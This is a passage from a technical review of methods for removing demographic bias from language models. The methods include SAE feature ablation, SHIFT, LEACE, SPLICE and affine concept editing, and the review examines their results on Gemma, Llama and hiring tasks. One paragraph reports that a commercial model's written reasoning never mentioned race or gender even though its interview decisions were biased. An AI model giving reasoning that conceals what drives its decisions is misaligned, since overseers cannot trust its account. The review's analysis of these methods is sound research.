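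Attribution mass does not measure the effect of removing all these features together. A feature that raises the answer's probability and one that lowers it both add to the mass, even though removing both may change nothing. The name tasks suggest that this matters, because Gemma-2-9B recognised gender from names about as well after the features with the highest attribution for that task were removed. If those features carried most of the influence on the answer, accuracy should have dropped. The model may also get the same information elsewhere, including from the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce. Comparing bias and accuracy after removing 10, 50, 100 and 200 features would be a better way to choose how many to remove.

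### What the selected features respond to

Shan and Mueller interpreted the features by looking at the texts that activate them, partly using Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. They describe five of the highest-attribution features from the name tasks. According to their labels, two respond to numbers and dates, two to programming code, and one to technical terms in scientific writing. One sample text is about a footballer's five-year contract, and another is about medical imaging. None of the five features responds to ethnic names or to words for men and women.

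Shan and Mueller propose that the model associates formal and technical language with competence, and competence with particular groups. The features would then be proxies, and removing them would weaken the stereotype without affecting what the model knows about names. They point out that similar features have high attribution for both race and gender, as expected if the same idea of competence were behind both stereotypes.

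The features may instead be general-purpose features the model needs to follow the instructions. The prompts contain a template with a placeholder in angle brackets, a requirement for exactly eight lines, and rules about hyphens and line breaks, though no academic prose. Features for code and numbers could well be active on such text. Since the race and gender prompts share this template, features that handle the format would have high attribution in both.

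Other evidence also supports this second reading. All five features are in layers 29 to 39, where, according to Arad and colleagues, the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effect on the output. A label such as "programming code" is therefore weak evidence about how the feature affects the choice between "Black" and "White". Attribution features also helped much less when the label came first. Shan and Mueller conclude that these features belong to processing specific to the task format, not to a universal mechanism of demographic reasoning. That conclusion fits poorly with a general association between formality and competence.

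When Shan and Mueller ablated the features with the highest attribution for recognising race from names, the model's racial labels for jobs became considerably more even, and most of its answers remained valid. Format alone cannot explain this. At least some of the removed features must have affected which label the model chose, though not necessarily the five that Shan and Mueller describe. The removed features were probably a mixture of some that favour particular labels and some that any labelling task would need.

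If the attribution features are general-purpose, ablating them should also damage other abilities, and there are signs that it does. Shan and Mueller write that these features "serve multiple computational roles beyond bias encoding". The perplexity of the model's outputs, which is higher the less predictable the text is to another language model, rose by about 30% on average after attribution ablations and by 4% after correlation ablations. One could test the explanation directly by asking the model to label fruits with colours in the same format. If the ablation also harmed those answers, the features would be general-purpose. Scoring features by the difference between the log-probabilities of two labels would remove most format features from the list before the ablation.

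### SHIFT and the use of human judgement

Marks and colleagues applied their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), to the Gemma-2-2B classifier of professors and nurses. Integrated gradients identify the influential features, and a person decides which to remove based on what activates each one and which words it promotes.

They also tested SHIFT on Pythia-70M, a much smaller open model, with and without retraining the classifier's final stage. The classifier for this model relied mainly on 67 features, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. The "worst group" is the one the classifier got right least often, out of four: male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

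| Pythia-70M classifier | Profession correct | Output matches gender | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing random features is an easy baseline to beat, since most SAE features are inactive on any given text. But SHIFT also came close to the classifier trained on balanced data, even though it used only the one-sided biographies. For Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT alone improved overall accuracy, but accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose only from 18.2% to 50.0%. Retraining the classifier after SHIFT raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%.

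The test may have been too easy, because the biographies are full of words like "she", "his" and "Mrs". Other researchers repeated the Pythia experiment but removed only ten features, all from the token embeddings, before the model processes them, and accuracy still reached 85.6%. They also deleted the gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text. It reached 93.7% accuracy without removing any features. Both SHIFT and deleting words therefore work on this task, but SHIFT's success does not show that SAEs can isolate a more abstract idea of gender.

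A list of job titles contains no pronouns to delete, so if Gemma-2-9B calls a carpenter male, the association must come from what the model has learned about carpenters. It is also harder for people to judge which features carry the bias here. A feature that responds to "she" is obviously about gender, but nobody can tell from a sentence about a footballer's contract whether a feature contributes to a racial stereotype.

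### Removing features one at a time

Ablating 100 features per layer doesn't show what any single feature does. Tumurchuluun and colleagues ablated features individually in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They chose the features using a set of questions called MBBQ. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable with the phone. The researchers recorded SAE activity at the answer, once for "grandfather", which fits the stereotype, and once for "grandson". For each social category and each layer, they kept the features whose activity differed most between the two answers.

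This comparison holds the format constant, and the features found this way look very different from Shan and Mueller's. One set of SAEs had descriptions for 139 of the features, and 123 of these descriptions matched the category the feature was chosen for. The matching features responded to things like pronouns, family roles, body weight and mental illness. This supports the view that many of Shan and Mueller's features concern the format. But the two answers differ in just these kinds of words, so the method was bound to find features that detect them.

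The researchers then measured the effect of each ablation on SHADES, a separate collection of stereotypes in many languages, using its English, Spanish and Dutch versions. They did this for four sets of SAEs:

| SAEs | Model | Ablations that reduced bias | Significant reductions | Language-agnostic features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 9.6% | 18% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 3.1% | 6% |
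| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | 50.6% | 4.3% | 6% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4% | 1.8% | 7% |

Even if ablating features had no systematic effect, it would reduce bias about half the time, and about 2.5% of ablations would appear to reduce it significantly at the usual 5% threshold. Only Llama-Scope is far above both figures. Ablating features in the two multilingual sets had almost no effect on average, which may be because these sets are hardly sparse. In Qwen-Multi, about 26,900 of 32,768 features are active at once, so removing one changes very little. Even in Llama-Scope, more than a third of the ablations failed to reduce bias, and the average ablation made bias worse for stereotypes about disability. A feature about the right subject can push the model away from the stereotype, in which case removing it increases bias.

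Tumurchuluun and colleagues call a feature language-agnostic if ablating it has a similar effect in all the languages. They divide the standard deviation of the effects by their average size and require a result below 0.5. Changes of −0.10, −0.08 and −0.12 would pass, while changes of −0.10, +0.05 and −0.02 would fail. Between 6% and 18% of the features passed. When they applied the same test across social categories such as age, gender and disability, no feature passed in any of the four sets.

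This is evidence against a general bias feature that one could switch off for all groups at once. It is weaker evidence that each feature is specific to one stereotype, because a feature with no real effect produces small changes in random directions and also fails the test. Either way, anyone removing bias has to select features separately for each kind of bias and check how ablating them affects the other kinds.

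### SAEs for other models

Shan and Mueller could not repeat their ablations on Llama because the available SAEs gave attribution scores that were either zero or too low to be useful. The results from Llama-Scope, however, show that Llama SAEs can contain features that measurably affect bias. The findings may differ because Shan and Mueller used versions of Llama trained to follow instructions, while Llama-Scope describes the base model.

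SAEs made for instruction-tuned models are now easier to find. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2*. For the instruction-tuned versions, they trained the SAEs further on the models' own replies to users. *Qwen-Scope* covers all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, though only the 27-billion-parameter one is instruction-tuned. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Researchers can now try the job-title experiment on these other models, but the attributions may not be strong enough.

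The credit study *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* reports a discouraging early result. Its SAEs, taken from Gemma Scope 2, isolated no race feature in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. However, the study ranked features by how strongly their activity correlated with the racial association of an applicant's name, after controlling for income, credit score and other details of the application. Attribution might have found features that affect the decision without any obvious connection to race, as it did in Gemma-2-9B.

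## Removing the features: zeroing, projection and affine editing

Removing a feature means replacing its value, because later layers still use the activation. The usual replacements are zero, an average, or the midpoint between two groups. These can remove the same information but do very different amounts of damage to the model's abilities.

### Zero or the average

Shan and Mueller set the selected features to zero. In the main version of the prompt, they make this change only at the last token of each name or job title. Mean ablation instead sets each feature to its average strength $\bar f_i$ over some collection of texts. If $S$ is the set of features selected in a layer, the later layers then receive

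$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} \left(f_i(x) - \bar f_i\right) v_i$$

Replacing each $\bar f_i$ with 0 gives the formula for zeroing. Both methods give the feature the same strength for every job, so it can no longer help the model distinguish between jobs. The two results differ only by a constant. Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 on the half of the jobs that the model classifies as male, and 0 on the others. Zeroing sets it to 0 everywhere, and mean ablation sets it to 2 everywhere. Suppose another feature on the list responds to the prompt's format and has a strength between 9 and 11 on every job. Mean ablation changes it by at most 1, while zeroing removes all of it, even though the constant part could not have favoured one job over another.

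Shan and Mueller argue in a footnote that setting SAE features to zero is a principled choice, and that with a well-trained SAE it is equivalent to mean ablation of the activation itself. This is reasonable for features that are inactive on most texts, because their average is close to zero. It is less convincing for features that are active on every line of the prompt, which may include the format features among their attribution features.

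Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the constant matters. Replacing a component's value deletes information about the input, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or end up in a state that never occurred in training. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that does the least harm:

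$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\left(M(x, a),\, M(x)\right)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x,a)$ is its output when the component is fixed at the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. The test used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero and 33.0% of the loss with the mean. Any constant deletes the same information, so nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing came from the choice of zero rather than from the deletion. But the components were attention heads and MLP blocks, and zero is a much less ordinary value for those than for an SAE feature.

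*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found less difference between zeroing and replacing with the mean on six tasks in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods caused similar average drops in accuracy, and the drops were strongly correlated (0.97 for whole components and 0.80 to 0.98 for neurons). *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than the mean in image-recognition networks. One likely reason is that many units in such networks are inactive on most images, so zero is a normal value for them. Neither replacement always does less damage, so finding the gentler one for a given model requires testing both.

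Even well-chosen features can support unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* zeroed SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, removing an average of 226 per task across the whole model. Addition lost all of its accuracy when its own features were removed, and three multiple-choice tasks lost 55–72% of theirs. But these four tasks also lost 26–31% when the removed features had been chosen for another task. Zeroing leaves the SAEs' error terms untouched, and these held between 6% and 53% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer.

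### Projecting out a direction

Projection does not require an SAE. Given a bias direction $u$ of length 1, it subtracts everything that lies along $u$:

$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u$$

The reading along $u$, $u \cdot x$, is then zero for every input. As in the earlier example of overlapping features, let the activation be $x = \alpha t + \beta u$, where $t$ is a unit task direction whose cosine with $u$ is $c$. The task feature keeps a fraction $1 - c^2$ of its strength.

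An oblique edit can avoid this loss by subtracting a different vector:

$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,v, \qquad v = \frac{u - ct}{1 - c^2}$$

Since $u \cdot v = 1$, the reading along $u$ becomes $u \cdot x - u \cdot x = 0$. Since $t \cdot v = 0$, the reading along $t$ does not change. But the length of $v$ is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so the edit moves the activation further as the overlap grows:

| Cosine $c$ | Task signal left by ordinary projection | Length of $v$ in the oblique edit |
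|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.29 |

The oblique edit therefore shifts the damage to other directions. If a third ability uses the direction of $v$, then at $c = 0.9$ the oblique edit changes that ability's reading by 2.29 for every unit of bias reading, compared with 0.44 for ordinary projection.

Keeping the task reading can also keep some of the bias. Take $c = 0.5$, a task feature with strength $\alpha = 2$ and a bias feature with strength $\beta = 4$:

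| Edit | Reading along $u$ | Reading along $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 |
| Ordinary projection | 0 | 1.5 |
| Oblique edit | 0 | 4 |
| Subtracting $\beta u$ | 1 | 2 |

Half of the original task reading of 4 comes from the task feature. The other half comes from the bias feature, which points partly along $t$, and the oblique edit preserves that half too. Subtracting $\beta u$ leaves only the task feature's contribution, but the task feature points partly along $u$, so the reading along $u$ is still 1. Zeroing an SAE feature has the same effect as subtracting $\beta u$ if the SAE has estimated $\beta$ correctly. The best choice therefore depends on whether the harm comes from the bias feature itself or from what later layers read along $u$.

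Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, compared zeroing and projection on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They wanted to remove gender from its representations of celebrity photographs without making it worse at recognising hair colour. They selected SAE features the same way for both methods, then either zeroed them and used the SAE's reconstruction, or combined them into a single axis and projected it out. They built this axis from either the encoder weights, which detect the features, or the decoder weights, which write them back.

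| Edit | Gender skew (KL divergence) | Hair-colour score for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zeroing the features | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projecting out the decoder axis | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Projecting out the encoder axis | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Encoder axis with interpolation | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The hair-colour score is the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. Zeroing lowered the worst group's score almost to 0.5, while projection on the encoder axis removed more of the skew and did less damage. Part of the damage from zeroing may come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Interpolating the encoder weights before the projection restored nearly all the accuracy but lost more than half of the reduction in skew.

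### Least-squares erasure

Projection does not specify which direction to remove. A model may also encode gender along several directions, so a classifier might still recover it after one is removed. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) solved this problem for linear classifiers, which predict from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. They proved that such a classifier cannot use the activations to predict a group label if and only if every group has the same average activation.

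One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average activation. If all groups have the same average activation, the predictor's average output is the same for all of them. When the loss function is convex, as in logistic regression, variation around that average output cannot reduce the expected loss. The predictor therefore does no better than one that ignores the activation.

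LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. For two groups whose average activations differ by $\delta$, the general formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activation vary together (it must be invertible for this version). The fraction measures how far $x$ has moved from the average in the direction of the group difference, after allowing for those correlations. Subtracting that multiple of $\delta$ moves both group averages to $\mu$. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection is the special case in which the activations have an average of zero and no correlations, with equal variance in every direction.

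LEACE also handles overlapping directions well. If the strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the earlier example vary independently and only $\beta$ differs between the groups, LEACE removes the group difference in $\beta u$ and leaves $\alpha t$ unchanged, however small the angle between $t$ and $u$. It removes some of the task feature only when $\alpha$ also differs between the groups.

LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose all men have the value 0 along some axis, while half of the women have −2 and half have 2. The averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but a classifier that uses the distance from zero identifies everyone correctly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could do the same. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in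 detail how the data were generated.

The researchers tested LEACE on BERT, an older Google language model, by removing gender from its representations of short biographies. A classifier that predicted people's professions lost little accuracy, falling from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. This can happen because LEACE guarantees equal average representations for men and women overall, but not within each profession.

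Belrose and colleagues also compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older method that gives the same guarantee but ignores the correlations. They used each method to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL. Removing random directions had no visible effect on the loss. After SAL, LLaMA predicted text worse than a model that uses only token frequencies, which would score 2.90. Belrose and colleagues conclude that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the models depend on parts of speech.

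### Preserving what the task needs

Gender and profession are correlated in the job tasks, and in such cases LEACE can remove a lot of useful information. Holstege and colleagues showed this with biographies in which 90% of the professors were men and 90% of the other people were women. They measured how much of the covariance between BERT's representations and the "professor" label remained after removing gender. LEACE left 7% of the covariance's original squared length, and SAL left 0.1%.

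Their oblique projection, SPLICE, adds a condition to LEACE. If $P$ is the matrix that edits the activation, $\Sigma_{xz}$ its covariance with the unwanted concept and $\Sigma_{xy}$ its covariance with the task label, SPLICE finds the smallest edit for which

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

LEACE requires only the left-hand equation. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses the name SPLINCE for the same method.

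Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on Llama models with sentence openings about 101 occupations. Each occupation had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They estimated the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word, where a factor of 1 means no influence.

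| Edit to the last layer | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed nearly all of the stereotype's influence, and SPLICE kept the most factual influence. SPLICE preserved the covariance but still changed the model's behaviour. The factual influence rose by half in Llama 2 and fell by almost a third in Llama 3. With SPLICE applied to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factor reached 78.17.

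SPLICE also helps less when the correlation is weak. On a set of biographies covering 28 professions, accuracy was 81.31% before the edit, 81.07% after LEACE and 81.11% after SPLICE. On WinoBias, a test in which the model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, SPLICE helped two of three Llama models when the researchers edited only the last layer. In Llama 2 7B, its performance declined as they edited more layers. SPLICE preserves the task's covariance even when that requires a larger edit, so it can distort the activation badly.

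The choice among these methods matters because the rest of the language model stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues prove that all methods that remove the same directions give the same predictions if one retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

### Affine concept editing and the hiring experiment

Affine concept editing removes the same direction as projection but does not move activations to zero. It moves their reading along $u$ to the midpoint $m$ between the two groups:

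$$x' = x - (u \cdot x - m)\,u, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(u \cdot \mu_1 + u \cdot \mu_2\right)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two groups' average activations. If the groups average 100 and 102 along $u$, the edit sets every activation to 101 along $u$, which moves a typical activation by about 1. Projection would move it by about 101 to remove the same difference.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this method on models that decided whether to invite job applicants to an interview. They took real CVs from the information technology sector and changed only the names, to signal whether the applicant was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

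In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept the racial bias of the four open models below 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12%, including in commercial models of the time such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The details from Meta's careers page raised the racial bias of Mistral Small 24B from 2% to 11%. Removing the phrases about diversity from that page did not remove the bias in the commercial models.

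The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Affine editing requires access to the activations, so they could edit only the open models. They found the race and gender directions using a separate set of artificial decision scenarios. For each layer, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. They applied the edit to every token in every layer. Bias fell below 2.5% in every setting, and usually below 1%. The edit also reduced the bias when an affiliation with a historically Black college, rather than a name, suggested the applicant's race. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

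To check for general damage, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic and professional subjects:

| Model | Change in points | Score after the edit | Score before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 69.48% | 73.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 76.18% | 77.29% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 75.19% | 75.67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 79.82% | 79.92% |

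In preliminary tests, Karvonen and Marks set the readings along the race and gender directions to zero instead. This worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Zeroing and affine editing along the same direction differ only by the constant $m\,u$, which is the same for every applicant and so carries no information about race or gender. Affine editing also removes the distinction between groups, so the Gemma-3 models evidently failed because they lost that constant. They suggest that the cause may be Gemma-3's unusually large activations, which fits the example above, where zeroing moves the activation about a hundred times as far as affine editing does.

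The paper reports no figures for the zeroing tests. Dividing by the standard deviation also helped Gemma-3, so the constant may not explain the whole improvement. Still, changing the method while keeping the same target greatly changed the amount of damage, and someone who had tried only zeroing on Gemma-3 could have concluded that the model cannot work without representing race and gender.

Karvonen and Marks moved every token to a neutral point between the groups in every layer. This could also make it harder for a model to tell whether a name is male or female, and the MMLU scores do not rule that out.

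### Race subspaces that do not transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a more elaborate method. They asked Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, both trained to follow instructions, to accept or reject invented university and job applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. The bias score is 100 times the standard deviation of a model's decisions on the same profile across the four races, averaged over all profiles. A profile scores 0 if the model makes the same decision for all four versions and 50 if it accepts two and rejects two.

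Instead of a single direction, they looked for a subspace, a set of many directions, that represents race. They took the part of the activation inside a candidate subspace from one applicant's prompt and inserted it into another's:

$$h' = P^{\perp} h_{\text{target}} + P\, h_{\text{source}}$$

$P$ keeps only the part of the activation inside the subspace, and $P^{\perp}$ keeps only the part outside it. The subspace was adjusted until this swap changed the model's decision in the same way as swapping the names. For Gemma, the best subspaces predicted the effect of a name swap in 84–85% of cases. These subspaces had 500 dimensions, almost a quarter of the activation's 2,048.

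To reduce the bias, Nguyen and Tan either replaced the contents of the subspace with their average over all races or projected the subspace out. The results for Gemma were:

| Edit | University: bias score | University: accepted | Job: bias score | Job: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 55.4% | 8.55 | 64.4% |
| Averaging the race subspace | 5.75 | 60.4% | 5.31 | 66.7% |
| Projecting out the race subspace | 2.60 | 62.9% | 0 | 0% |
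| Projecting out a random subspace | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Averaging reduced the bias by 57% for universities and 38% for jobs. Projection reduced it more for universities, but made the model reject every job applicant, which gives a perfect bias score. As with Gemma-3, setting the reading to zero broke the model, while replacing it with an average did not. Removing a random subspace also broke the model, so removing this many dimensions can be enough to break it, whatever they represent.

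The subspaces also transferred poorly. Averaging a subspace that Nguyen and Tan found with the university task reduced bias in the job task from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they presented the same university applicants as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging the subspace cut the acceptance rate from 40.9% to 3.8%. When they stated the applicant's race openly, averaging the subspace lowered the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the entire activation lowered it almost as much, to 5.05. For Llama, averaging reduced the bias by 32% in the university task, failed in the job task and did not transfer.

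Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, took their directions from artificial scenarios and used them successfully on real CVs with very different prompts. Their artificial data came from a set with 116 scenario templates, and they averaged over all tokens, so anything specific to one template would have tended to cancel out. Nguyen and Tan used much smaller models and fitted hundreds of dimensions to the last token of a single template per task, which makes it easier to capture the format along with race. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, report that a projection method they developed for gender bias also worked for racial bias, so these edits don't always transfer poorly. But anyone who uses one should test it on every prompt format the model will be given, and check the acceptance rate along with the bias score.

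## The Gemma-2 experiment: what ablation did on average

Shan and Mueller used the simplest of these edits, setting SAE features to zero, and measured its effect on both bias and demographic recognition.

### The tasks and the baseline

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B labelled names by race or gender, and job titles by race, gender or level of education. There were 400 names, 50 for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Each name appeared in four lists of eight, which gave 200 lists, each with one prompt for race and one for gender. The job titles filled another 41 lists, each with one prompt for each of the three kinds of label, for a total of 523 prompts. Shan and Mueller ran them with the label after each item, as in "Jack - White", and again with the label before it.

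The model always chose its most probable next token, so repeating a prompt would have produced the same answers. A job's eight answers can differ only because the other titles in the list and their order changed.

Even an unbiased model would score above zero on average, because each job has so few answers. A model that picked among the four racial labels at random would average about 0.32 bits, since eight random picks rarely split evenly. For gender, the average would be about 0.10 bits. Gemma-2-9B started well above both, at 0.910 bits for race and 0.686 for gender.

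The model identified gender from names with 87.3% accuracy. Many of its errors involved names such as Chiharu and Jiao, and it often defaulted to "female" when it was wrong.

### Race

Shan and Mueller removed the attribution, correlation, intersection and non-overlap feature sets one at a time, choosing the features on either the name task or the job task. The table shows the results for race, with bias measured in bits.

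| Features removed | Chosen on names: name accuracy | Chosen on names: job bias | Chosen on jobs: name accuracy | Chosen on jobs: job bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Intersection | 95.1% | 1.784 | 94.6% | 0.911 |
| Non-overlap | 93.1% | 0.615 | 94.5% | 0.653 |

Removing the attribution features from the name task reduced bias by 34% and lowered name accuracy by two percentage points, or about 32 of 1,600 answers. Random labelling would still give a bias score of 0.32, and the ablation removed about half of the bias above that level. The score fell for many jobs, including sheriffs (by 1.45 bits), engineers (1.27) and cashiers (1.09), but rose for a few, including janitors.

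Removing the name task's correlation features increased bias by 24%. Removing the job task's correlation features increased bias by 11% and reduced name accuracy to 81.1%. In their main text, Shan and Mueller describe this second change in bias as a "minimal bias improvement", but their table and appendix show an increase.

Removing the intersection set from the name task nearly doubled the bias, to 1.784 out of a possible 2 bits. A job with seven identical answers and one different one scores 1.46, so the model must have given most jobs the same racial label in all eight answers. The score would be the same whether each job got its own stereotyped label or all the jobs shared one. The model still recognised race from names as well as before.

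The attribution set consists of the intersection and the non-overlap set, but the effects of removing these two parts do not add up. Removing the intersection alone raised the score by 0.874 bits, but removing it together with the non-overlap set gave almost the same result as removing the non-overlap set alone (0.599 and 0.615). The effect of removing a feature therefore depends heavily on which other features remain, and one cannot classify the intersection features as biased or protective in themselves.

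### Gender

| Features removed | Chosen on names: name accuracy | Chosen on names: job bias | Chosen on jobs: name accuracy | Chosen on jobs: job bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 0.686 | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 | 87.6% | 0.690 |
| Intersection | 87.5% | 0.688 | 87.5% | 0.693 |
| Non-overlap | 88.1% | 0.638 | 87.3% | 0.663 |

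Shan and Mueller consider the attribution features from the name task the best choice for gender, because removing them reduced bias by 6.1% and slightly improved name accuracy. They write that all the gender ablations improve accuracy and reduce bias, but in the table, three of the eight sets slightly increase bias and two leave accuracy unchanged.

The 6.1% reduction probably comes from about three answers out of 328. Shan and Mueller report that nearly all jobs kept exactly the same score and that the largest changes were for cooks (−0.59 bits), CEOs (−0.54) and supervisors (−0.54). These three jobs account for nearly all of the average reduction. A job scores 1 bit if its eight answers all agree and 0.46 if they split seven to one, so the drops for CEOs and supervisors each match one changed answer. The drop for cooks matches a shift from unanimous answers to a six-to-one split, with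 one answer missing.

Removing features chosen for education reduced gender bias more than removing features chosen for gender. Removing the education attribution set lowered it to 0.619 bits, and removing the education non-overlap set lowered it to 0.614. These differences also amount to only a few answers, but they provide no evidence that the search for gender features found the ones most responsible for gender bias.

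### Education and prior collapse

The education score, which uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' record as its reference, started at 1.692 bits. The table shows the score after removing features chosen on each of the three job tasks.

| Features removed | Chosen for education | Chosen for race | Chosen for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 2.969 | 2.018 | 2.266 |
| Correlation | 1.172 | 1.565 | 1.650 |
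| Intersection | 1.600 | 1.614 | 1.677 |
| Non-overlap | 2.872 | 2.927 | 2.266 |

Removing the education attribution features increased the score by 75.5%. Shan and Mueller attribute this to prior collapse, in which the model gives the most common answer whatever the question. They give three examples. The scores below are calculated from the Bureau's 2009 table, *Educational attainment for workers 25 years and older by detailed occupation*, so the scores for teachers differ slightly from those given earlier.

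| Job | Answers before | Answers after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75% bachelor, 25% master | 100% bachelor | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Counselor | 25% bachelor, 75% master | 86% bachelor, 14% high school | 0.53 | about 1.5 |
| Developer | 88% bachelor, 12% master | 100% bachelor | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The model's answers about counselors changed most. Before the ablation, it mostly answered that they had a master's degree, which is the most common level among American counselors. After the ablation, it never gave that answer. Shan and Mueller suggest that the removed features encode statistical shortcuts, and that without them the model falls back on the education level most frequent in its training data.

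Shan and Mueller did not measure that frequency, however. In their experiment, the model's most common answer before ablation was "associate" (40.5%), ahead of "bachelor" (31.1%), so it did not simply fall back on its usual answer. All three examples are also jobs where a bachelor's degree is common. If ablation had made the model ignore the job entirely, it would have answered "bachelor" for janitors too, but they report no such example.

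The three examples cannot explain the size of the average increase either. Scores rose by about 0.8 bits for teachers, 1.0 for counselors and 0.4 for developers, but the average over all jobs rose by 1.28, so the scores for some other jobs must have risen by more than that. A collapse to "bachelor" would raise scores most for jobs where few workers have a bachelor's as their highest degree. In the 2009 table, only 0.8% of lawyers do, so answering "bachelor" for every lawyer would score about 7 bits.

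Removing the correlation features instead lowered the education score by 30.7%, the largest improvement for education. The answers became more varied. For CEOs, 62% of the answers were "doctoral" before the ablation and 75% were "master" after it, which is closer to the real distribution. But the answers for lawyers went from all "doctoral" to 43% "doctoral", 29% "master" and 29% "bachelor". According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, more than 99.5% of American lawyers needed a professional degree for their job in 2024. With the 2009 table as the reference, the score for lawyers rises from 0.05 to about 2.0 bits.

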